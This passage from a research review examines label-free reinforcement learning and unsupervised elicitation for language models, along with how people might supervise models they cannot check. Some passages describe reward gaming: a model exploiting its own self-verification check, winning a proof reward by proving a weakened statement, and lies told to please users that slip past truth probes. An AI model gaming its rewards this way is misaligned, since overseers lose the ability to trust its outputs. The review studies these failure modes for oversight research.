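| AIME 2024 | Majority vote | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| AIME 2024 | EVOL-RL | 20.6% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |

When the model trained on AIME 2024 itself with majority votes, its pass@1 and pass@16 on that test became equal, so it solved 5 of the 30 problems on every try and the other 25 on none. The base model could solve about 10 within 16 tries. The 8-billion-parameter version ended up at 20.0% on both measures, down from a pass@16 of 39.4%. The theorem's prediction does seem to hold here, because each question came to have the same outcome on every try, and correct answers that had been in the minority no longer appeared.

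Across two model sizes, three training sets and five tests, majority voting lowered pass@16 in 24 of 30 cases, left it unchanged in one and raised it in five. All five increases came from the 8-billion-parameter model, four of them after training on MATH-500. A 35-billion-parameter model trained for only 30 steps on AIME 2024 also improved, rising from 80.8% to 86.2% on AIME 2024 and very slightly on AIME 2025. Voting therefore doesn't always narrow coverage, which fits the pass@64 results that Wilson and colleagues found early in training.

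Still, the drops appear at only 16 tries, whereas Yue and colleagues found that base models usually needed tens or hundreds of tries to catch up with models trained on verified rewards.

At several points in training on MATH-500, the same researchers also took the questions where the majority answer was wrong and counted how many had at least one correct response. Under majority voting, this share fell from 46.6% at the start to 34.4% after 180 steps. Part of the fall may be because questions that still have a wrong majority late in training are likely to be harder. But under EVOL-RL the share stayed at about 50%, and pass@16 on MATH-500 rose from 89.3% to 93.9%.

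The evidence for larger k comes from EMPO, which rewards each answer by its share of the group. On two mathematics tests, Zhang and colleagues compared a base model with one version trained with EMPO and another trained with verified rewards. Both trained versions beat the base model at 16 or 32 tries, but with many more tries the base model caught up and sometimes passed them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that EMPO makes the model better at selecting reasoning it had already learned in pretraining.

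### Ways to slow the decline

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so correct answers for 1% of the DAPO questions were enough to choose a stopping point. They also trained on only the easiest third of the questions, those on which the base model's rollouts agreed most. Selecting questions this way needs no answer key, and accuracy held up over three passes, at a level comparable to training on the full set with correct answers. The vote is also most likely to be right when agreement is strong, so the result fits the surfacing view well.

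RESTRAIN changes the reward. Instead of choosing one winner, Yu and colleagues treat every answer in the group as a possible label and give more common answers more weight. Suppose answer j has a share fⱼ of the rollouts and a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1. If the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, the total advantage of a response with answer a is

wₐ − Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ.

If the weights equal the shares, this is the same as cluster frequency, which penalized the correct answer in the divisor example less than majority voting did. Yu and colleagues use a different weighting curve, but it still favors more common answers. A correct minority answer is therefore never reinforced more strongly than the leading wrong one, though its probability may fall more slowly than under majority voting.

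When even the leading answer has very few votes, RESTRAIN sets all rewards to zero and gives every rollout the same negative advantage, which moves probability toward responses the model did not sample. It also gives less weight to questions on which the base model's answers disagreed. These weights stay fixed, so the model's growing confidence during training cannot inflate them.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN averaged 51.0% across six tests, compared with 42.2% for training with ordinary voting and 51.4% for training with correct answers. Much of this result comes from a multiple-choice science test, on which RESTRAIN beat training with correct answers by 7 points. Without that test, the averages are about 44.9% for RESTRAIN, 38.7% for voting and 46.9% for correct answers. RESTRAIN's improvement over voting is still large, but these are single-try scores, which can rise without any increase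 in coverage.

Another method, Co-Reward, asks the model each question in two wordings. A response earns one reward for matching the vote on the original wording and another for matching the vote on the new wording. This should weaken mistakes that depend on phrasing, but a mistake the model makes under both wordings would still win both votes. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* reports that Co-Reward raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 13.6% but lowered its pass@16 from 32.4% to 25.9%. The model's pass@16 on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 hardly changed.

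EVOL-RL has the best results on coverage. Responses that match the vote get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and all others get one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, a response scores higher if its reasoning is less similar to that of the other rollouts, as measured by a separate model that turns text into vectors. The method also adds an entropy bonus and raises the upper clipping limit, so that rare responses with high rewards can gain probability faster.

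At first, responses become shorter and less varied under EVOL-RL, much as they do under ordinary voting. Later, length, variety and accuracy all recover. Majority-vote accuracy on AIME 2025 also keeps rising after the point in training where it levels off under ordinary voting. This is the best sign in these experiments that label-free gains can build on one another, at least for a time.

EVOL-RL raised pass@16 above the base model's in 29 of the 30 cases, but this doesn't show that the trained model can solve questions the base model couldn't. If training raises the success rate on a question from 1% to 4% per try, pass@16 rises from 15% to 48%, even though the base model already had a 92% chance of solving the question within 256 tries. Responses also grew much longer, averaging 1,983 tokens after 105 steps on MATH-500, compared with 488 under ordinary voting, so 16 tries took about four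 times as much computing.

The variety bonus also works without the vote. Adding the same three components to training that uses known correct answers raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points on AIME 2025. The components seem to fix a weakness in the training algorithm that affects training with any reward.

### Whether a lost gain was real

Collapse is strong evidence that a model can't keep improving indefinitely by voting on more and more questions, but much weaker evidence about whether the earlier gains were new abilities. A model could learn to solve a kind of problem by step 300 and lose the ability by step 1,000. A gain that lasts, meanwhile, may only be reliable use of an old ability.

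A collapsed model may not have lost much, either. Jin and colleagues took models trained with confidence rewards and continued training them with verified rewards for 40 steps. The table shows the LiveCodeBench accuracy they reached, compared with 15.4% for a model trained with verified rewards from the start:

| First reward | Switched at step 50 | Switched at step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
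| Negative entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Probability disparity | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Average log-probability | 14.3% | 13.9%, then 12.9% |

The paper concludes that verified rewards cannot repair a late collapse. The self-certainty result supports this, but the results for negative entropy and probability disparity do not. With either of those rewards, a model that switched to verified rewards after 105 steps came within about half a point of one that switched at step 50. It had mostly kept its ability to solve the problems, even though it had nearly stopped reasoning at length before the switch. Starting with self-rewarded training also brought no benefit, since none of the switched models beat the one trained on verified rewards throughout.

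To test whether a temporary gain reflected a new ability, researchers would need to save the model at its peak, find the questions it had just learned to solve, and sample the base model hundreds of times on each. Du and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller scale after training with correct answers.

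## Where new information can enter without human labels

Training without human labels can still bring in outside information. If a model predicts what a short program will print, running the program shows whether the prediction was right. The reward then depends on the program's actual output, and nobody has to write an answer key. He et al. expect more from rewards of this kind than from rewards based on the model's confidence or on votes among its answers. They argue that a compiler stays equally reliable as the model changes, whereas a vote changes with the model.

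Of the sources of reward, program execution and proof checking depend least on the model being trained. Human-written text, a second model's judgment and the model's own checking depend on it more, and a vote among the model's answers to questions it invented depends on it most.

### Running programs

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming exercises that it invented. The model writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program twice. If the program crashes or gives two different outputs, the system discards it. Otherwise the model gets one of three exercises: predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The interpreter checks the answer. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

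The model also earns a reward for inventing useful exercises. If s is its average success rate on an exercise, the reward is

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

An exercise the model solves in one of eight tries earns 0.875, and one it solves in four of eight earns 0.5. The formula therefore favors exercises the model can solve but rarely does. These are the exercises where correct rewards can increase coverage and where a majority vote is most likely to pick a wrong answer.

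The Python interpreter supplies the true result of each computation from outside the model. An ideal reasoner could work out every result from the rules of Python, so by the information argument the interpreter adds no information. But a real model makes mistakes when it traces a program, and the interpreter exposes them even when most rollouts agree on the same wrong output.

Although the exercises contained only programs, the training also helped with mathematics. The average score of a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialized for programming rose from 23.9% to 39.1% across six mathematics tests. Larger models gained more on programming and mathematics combined. The versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points.

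Some of this is probably elicitation. The same training raised the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B from 27.5% to 38.4% in mathematics, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model already scores 37.0%. Every score comes from a single greedy answer, so the results don't show whether the trained models can solve problems that the base models would miss in hundreds of tries.

The method works only for questions that someone can turn into a program. An interpreter cannot show which company made a bus or whether an essay is good. Zhao, Wu and colleagues also left out programs with random outputs, because checking those takes more than a simple comparison.

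### Checking proofs

A proof checker such as Lean can test mathematical arguments automatically, as an interpreter can test programs. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker verifies every step. As He and colleagues point out, a mathematician may need years to find a proof that Lean can check in seconds. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained on millions of problems translated automatically into formal language.

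A proof checker is stricter than an answer key that covers only the final answer, because it rejects lucky guesses and faulty steps. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If the translation of the original problem into that statement drops a condition, the model can earn the reward for proving something easier. The model must also sometimes find a valid proof, since a group of rollouts that all fail produces no update.

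AI can reach results that appear in no training text. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Nobody had a proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, so no model could have read one. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof as correct. This doesn't show that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself could produce such a result, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, regardless of how many of the model's attempts agree with it.

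### Text as the answer key

Ordinary text can also supply a reward, because a prediction of what comes next can be checked against the text itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons before it predicts the next token, and gets a reward if the prediction matches the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does the same with segments of text instead of single tokens.

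*RLP* (2025) describes a method that rewards reasoning by how much it helps the prediction. If c is the reasoning and xₜ is the real next token, the reward is

r = log p(xₜ | earlier text, c) − log p̄(xₜ | earlier text),

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the real token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. Becoming more confident in a wrong token thus lowers the reward, whereas self-certainty and negative entropy would raise it.

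Unlike an interpreter or a proof checker, text written by people can supply facts that nobody could deduce. But reinforcement learning is an indirect way to learn them. When the reward depends on an exact match, a model that never guesses the right token learns nothing from the text, while ordinary pretraining raises that token's probability directly.

Rewarding the reasoning makes more sense when a text gives a result but leaves out the steps. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) notes that a passage may state a mathematics problem and its answer without the derivation. Rewarding a model for predicting the answer can encourage it to work out the missing steps. However, the model earns the same reward if it reaches the answer through bad reasoning or remembers the passage from pretraining. If the text is wrong, the reward favors repeating the error.

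Researchers also disagree about how much text is left to use. The supply is effectively unbounded according to He and colleagues, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues say a shortage of good human-written text is already a problem for pretraining.

### A second model's judgment

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the reward from a second model, which they call the verifier. The verifier doesn't write a verdict. A program runs it over the response and records how probable it finds each token:

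rₜ = log π_V(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y).

The reward is higher when the verifier assigns the response a higher probability. The method doesn't need a final answer to compare, so it also works for open-ended requests.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters from four families, mostly with a larger Google model as the verifier. Two language models judged the responses to 805 prompts. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons with their starting versions, counting a tie as half a win.

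Changing the verifier gives a rough idea of how much came from outside. The table shows the win rates of Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Verifier | Against the starting model | Against Qwen's instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 23.0% |
| A model with random parameters | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, from Google | 70.0% | 34.0% |

With itself as the verifier, the model already beat its starting version comfortably. Against the stronger opponent, it improved by only 2 points that way, compared with 11 when Gemma was the verifier. Gemma was also the more capable model, so the comparison doesn't separate independence from ability. (The paper reports a win over RENT, the negative-entropy method, as well, but its section on limitations says that nobody ran that baseline.)

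A model trained this way can pick up what the verifier knows, and there is a natural limit to that. For whole responses, the expected reward equals

E[log π_V(y)] = −KL(π ‖ π_V) − H(π),

where π is the model in training and H(π) is its entropy. Raising this quantity makes the model more like the verifier and less varied. Without any restraint, the model would end up always giving the verifier's single most probable response. This is sharpening too, but toward another model's preferences. If the verifier also forgets that 1 and 60 divide 60, it may well prefer the answer 10.

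### An independent judge and a model's own votes

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how likely a model's answer is to be right from how often the model was right on similar past questions when its confidence was about the same. The method therefore needs a right-or-wrong label for each stored answer. The paper compares labels from a second model with labels from the model's own votes, though not in reinforcement learning.

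The researchers first replaced the true labels with the verdicts of a language model that never saw the answer key. This judge agreed with the true labels 91.1% of the time, and using its verdicts barely reduced the quality of the confidence estimates. A randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 87.1% of the time.

Labels from the model's own majority vote worked much worse, because they counted confident failures as successes. On questions where the majority was wrong, they raised the estimated confidence by 13 to 25 points compared with true labels. The method did better with no outcome labels than with majority-vote labels.

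The judge's advantage may come partly from making fewer mistakes than the vote, not only from its independence. The chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one fell by only 2 points where the vote matched the true labels at least 86% of the time, but by 14 to 24 points where the vote was often wrong. A cleaner test would compare a judge and a vote with the same error rate.

The study also did not update the model's parameters, so it shows which mistakes the labels contain but not what training on them would do. But the mistakes in voted labels are systematic, because they occur on questions where the model is confidently wrong. If these mistakes also push the parameters in a common direction, a larger batch will not cancel out their effect.

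### The model as its own checker

A model can also judge each of its answers separately instead of counting votes. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. With four numbers, there are up to 7,680 ways to choose the order, operations and brackets, but checking a proposed solution takes only a few steps of arithmetic.

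The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. They compared three rewards. The first was self-verification, in which the model writes a solution and is then prompted again to judge whether it is correct, and that judgment is the reward. The second was the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, one of the entropy rewards that had earlier led to repetition. The third was the true reward, computed by a program that evaluates the expression.

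Self-verification produced much higher accuracy than the entropy reward on both models. Around step 200, the share of self-given rewards that matched the true ones dropped, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own checking. The share then recovered and settled above one half, and the true reward rose throughout. Coin tosses would also match the true rewards about half the time, so this is a weak level of agreement, but it did recover, whereas majority voting collapsed.

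The result depended heavily on the wording of the second prompt. One version listed four conditions and asked for true or false. The other told the model to act as a strict checker, not to look for its own solution, and to reject anything that was not a valid expression before doing the arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the stricter prompt, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy started above 60%, higher than the base model's final accuracy, and ended above 80%.

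He and colleagues treat self-verification as an outside reward because it relies on the puzzles' solutions being easier to check than to find. But only the puzzle and the instructions come from outside. The model does the arithmetic behind each verdict, which is why the prompt and the earlier instruction tuning matter so much. A program that evaluates the expression would not depend on either. Countdown is therefore better evidence for Huang and colleagues' view that a model can judge responses better than it writes them, and that training can use this judgment to improve its responses.

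Self-verification still has a major advantage over voting, because it can reward a correct answer that appears only once. Even if correct answers are rare, training makes them more likely on average as long as the model accepts a higher share of correct answers than of wrong ones. The analysis by Wen and colleagues has a similar result for sound reasoning. Self-verification could in principle enable a model to solve puzzles that it would previously have missed in 1,024 tries. That would count as knowledge creation under the working definition, even though no information about the solutions came from outside. The Countdown results don't show whether this happened, because they only measure accuracy.

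Even if correct answers pass the check more often than wrong ones on average, training will favor expressions that use a number twice if those pass more often than correct ones. Self-verification also helps little when checking is as hard as solving. To check whether 60 has 10 divisors, a model has to list them again, and it may make the same mistake of leaving out 1 and 60.

### Invented questions with voted answers

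*R-Zero* (2025) uses no human-written questions or answers. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes problems, and another copy, the solver, answers each one several times. The challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's attempts at a problem give the same most common answer. The solver then trains on its own most common answers.

The only information from outside is the researchers' instructions. The solver gets endless practice near the limit of its ability, and what it learns on one problem may carry over to others, as Wilson and colleagues found with human-written problems. But the challenger gets the highest reward for problems the solver is unsure about, and votes are less reliable on those.

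The accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a much stronger model, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. One of R-Zero's developers told the site that this was a fundamental problem for the approach. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for VisPlay, a related method for questions about images, whose label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

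The same paper proposes computing the answers with a program. A model first turns an image into a structured description, and the program writes questions and works out their answers from it. The answers follow from the description, but the description can be wrong. In the paper's example, the description mislabels a mug as blue and puts it on the wrong side of a book. A separate checker tests each claim in the description, so the reliability of the answers depends on both the checker and the program.

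Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, keep the voted labels but drop any question on which the two leading answers have similar shares. This removes labels that another round of sampling might reverse, but not wrong answers that win by a wide margin, which votes alone cannot identify. Their method, DiagEvo, also uses a second language model to compare a failed response with one that matched the vote and describe where the reasoning went wrong. The challenger then writes new questions about that kind of mistake.

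They compared it with several other methods, including SPICE and DARC, which draw on collections of documents. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Method | Main outside source | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 41.8% | 50.0% | 24.7% |
| R-Zero | None | 47.9% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9% | 52.8% | 35.5% |
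| SPICE | Documents | 50.2% | 53.9% | 38.4% |
| DARC | Documents | 52.2% | 56.3% | 40.6% |
| DiagEvo | A second model | 53.5% | 57.4% | 41.9% |

Absolute Zero's reliable rewards gave it no clear advantage over R-Zero, whose rewards are unreliable. However, this comparison is a poor test of the interpreter's value, because Absolute Zero was trained only on programs and none of the nine tests covers programming. A one-point difference also means little here, because Wei and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took the figures for Absolute Zero, SPICE and DARC from an earlier paper.

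The methods that added documents or a second model scored higher, as one would expect if outside information helps. DiagEvo makes this less clear, because it had the best scores but still trained on voted labels. Replacing its 4-billion-parameter second model with a 235-billion-parameter one raised the average for Qwen3-8B-Base only from 57.4% to 58.2%. If DiagEvo worked mainly by passing on the second model's knowledge, a model almost sixty times larger should probably have made more difference. Better-chosen practice questions may explain much of DiagEvo's gain.

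## Whether surfacing competence is enough to supervise models people cannot check

Even if label-free training only surfaces abilities a model already has, it could help people supervise models more capable than they are. Supervisors wouldn't need to teach such a model the right answers, because they would only need to get it to produce them. But they couldn't check whether the answers it produced were right.

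*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for this hope. A model trained to imitate people repeats their mistakes, and one trained on human ratings may make mistakes that the raters can't detect. But keeping track of what is true helps with many tasks, so a model's activations may separate true statements from false ones even when its answers don't.

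The probes of Gekhman and colleagues learned from labelled answers. Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels, using a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each yes-no question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. A probe reads the model's activations and gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training the probe minimizes

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

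averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes the smaller one toward zero, so the probe can't do well by answering 0.5 to everything.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the researchers began one model's prompts with wrongly answered questions, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not. However, nothing in the formula determines which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers reported whichever reading was more accurate.

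### Consistency fits more than the truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the formula cannot single out the truth. For any yes-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal (1 for yes, 0 for no), a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. The property a probe finds therefore depends on which one stands out most in the activations.

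They tested this on movie reviews by adding a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies.

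Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the first test may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, but their broader argument doesn't depend on that test. They say that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and that many of those sets of beliefs are consistent too. Burns had suggested that there would be few such sets, so people could go through them and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many.

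Newer work offers some support to both sides. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction in a model that separates what people of a past era believed from what they would have rejected is almost at right angles to the direction for truth. A model can thus represent truth separately from popular belief, but a search without labels could find either one.

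*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that even probes trained on several kinds of labeled true and false statements missed lies told to please the user, unless the training data included such lies.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency among labels instead of activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled claims xᵢ and searches for the true-or-false labels yᵢ that maximize

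U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions).

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same problem, both labelled true. Without the penalty for contradictions, giving every claim the same label could score well.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. ICM starts by randomly labeling about eight claims. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the model's most likely label given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally if U falls, which helps the search recover from a bad start. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

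| Task | Source of the comparison labels | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging GSM8K solutions | Answer key | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful, harmless response (Alpaca) | Crowd workers | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | Answer key | 80.5% | 79.7% |

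The gender task is the closest to supervising a superhuman model, because human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also applied a version of ICM to Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used the pretrained model to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

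ICM fails when the desired concept is not *salient*, meaning that the model has no reason to sort the examples by it. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. For this reason among others, they say that people still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

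*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for ICM's successes. It argues for choosing the set of labels with the highest overall probability under the pretrained model, because that model is the best available approximation of the process that produced the data. This is a good reason to expect coherent labels to be right on average, but not on topics where most of the text is wrong.

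### Simpler methods and harder tests

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. The examples seem to help mainly by showing the model what the task is.

They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaked information about the correct labels. Its contradiction rule required two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their correct labels matched, so one obviously false answer could settle the harder ones. When they ran ICM on the Alpaca task themselves, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

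Shrivastava and colleagues found that with about 2,000 training examples, their own label-free methods came close to training on correct labels. With about 30,000, correct labels added roughly 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. They think the larger runs with correct labels taught the model something new. They didn't try ICM at that size, but the result is what one would expect if label-free methods can only elicit what a model already knows.

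In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) then made the tasks more like real supervision. They used contrast-consistent search, other probes and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute.

In one test, a model had to tell correct GSM8K solutions from incorrect ones while a character in the prompt agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution instead usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, so the drop seems to depend on how much the distraction stands out to the model. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were true.

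Another test used computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the label-free methods ranked a safe example above a malicious one at most 75% of the time. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers did so 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Correct labels for an easy, unrelated task can help more than consistency on the task itself.

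Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these would go unnoticed in practice. They could measure the failures only because they had the correct labels, which a supervisor of a superhuman model would lack.

Coherent labels can also describe a particular group's views. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to infer how people from different countries would answer an opinion survey. Its labels worked as well as the real answers, with 71.7% accuracy compared with 71.2%. So a coherent set of labels need not be the model's best estimate of the truth.

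### A superhuman model with one wrong belief

Suppose a model predicts better than any engineer whether welded steel joints will last 25 years. It has one false belief, that salt water doesn't weaken a certain alloy. The literature contains this error because the published tests were too short. Of 1,000 joints in the training set, 900 are on land and 100 are offshore, and none of the offshore joints will last. The model is right in 95% of its rollouts on each land joint, but in 90% of its rollouts on each offshore joint, it predicts that the joint will last.

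If majority voting takes every question to its initial majority answer, as in the theorem of He and colleagues, the results look like this:

| Measure | Land joints | Offshore joints | All joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward before training | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.945 |
| Average reward after training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy before training | 95% | 10% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy after training | 100% | 0% | 90% |

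The supervisor sees only the two rows of rewards. Agreement and confidence rise on every kind of joint, so nothing distinguishes the offshore joints from the rest. Even overall accuracy, if someone could measure it, would rise. More rollouts or a larger batch wouldn't help, because the wrong answer is already the model's most likely one and the offshore errors all have the same cause.

ICM would favor the false belief too. Suppose the model can predict each offshore label from the others with probability 0.95 if they all follow the false belief, but only 0.6 if they are all correct. The sum in U is then 100 × log 0.95, or about −5, for the false labels and 100 × log 0.6, or about −51, for the correct ones. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the false set gets the higher score.

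A few physical tests would expose the problem. If the model were right about 95% of offshore joints, the chance of it getting all three tested joints wrong would be about 1 in 8,000. Asking engineers wouldn't expose it, because they have read the same literature.

But three tests are enough only if someone thinks to examine offshore joints separately. If joints are chosen at random from the whole set, it takes 29 tests to have a 95% chance of including at least one offshore joint. Even then, a single wrong prediction might look like an ordinary mistake. If the false belief affected 1% of the joints instead of 10%, it would take 299 tests.

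### How often models share their mistakes

Wrong answers that agree with each other are common in real models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the larger model matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% of the time with it. Reasoning made such matches more likely for both models on all five tests.

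Reasoning also cut the average share of problems that a model got wrong more than half the time, from 37% to 14%. A better model thus makes fewer mistakes, but disagreement among its answers is less likely to reveal the ones that remain. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test that Althoubi tried clearly beat a plain majority vote.

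A second model might help detect errors that the first one misses. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a Qwen model consistently gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and a larger Llama model did the same on only 9.6% of them.

Other results are much less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

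The figures of 9.6% and 87% can both be true because they measure different things. The first is how often one model repeats another's persistent errors, while the second covers only models that have already failed, on questions with few answer options. A second model is a useful check on mistakes peculiar to the first, but a poor check on a false belief that both learned from the same literature.

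### Deciding whether to trust the training

If label-free training only surfaces knowledge the model already has, as He and colleagues hold, a supervisor should expect a more consistent version of the base model. Before training, the supervisor should test whether the model's most frequent answers in each field are mostly right. Fields that fail the test should stay out of the training set, because training would entrench the model's errors in them. The arithmetic of repeated voting applies to models of any size that meet its assumptions, but the evidence that real training runs behave this way comes mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

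Wilson and colleagues give the supervisor more reason for optimism. They argue that wrong votes do the most harm when they share a cause, so a supervisor should use its few checks to look for shared causes instead of estimating an overall error rate. If training can also produce abilities the base model lacked, tests done before training won't be enough. This advice is based only on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

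If much of the gain comes from format or memory, a higher score on a familiar test is no reason to trust a model in a field that has no test. A supervisor could train a second copy of the model with random rewards, test both copies on new questions, and count only the first copy's improvement beyond the second's. The reinforcement learning experiments behind this advice used mostly small models. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that random labels also helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the warning isn't limited to small models.

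The encouraging results for ICM come from larger models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, but the comparisons with correct labels used ordinary benchmarks on which the truth stood out fairly clearly. Canavan and colleagues ran their tests with distracting features on an 8-billion-parameter model. The truth might stand out more in a larger model, but so might popular beliefs, and these tests can't show which effect would be stronger.
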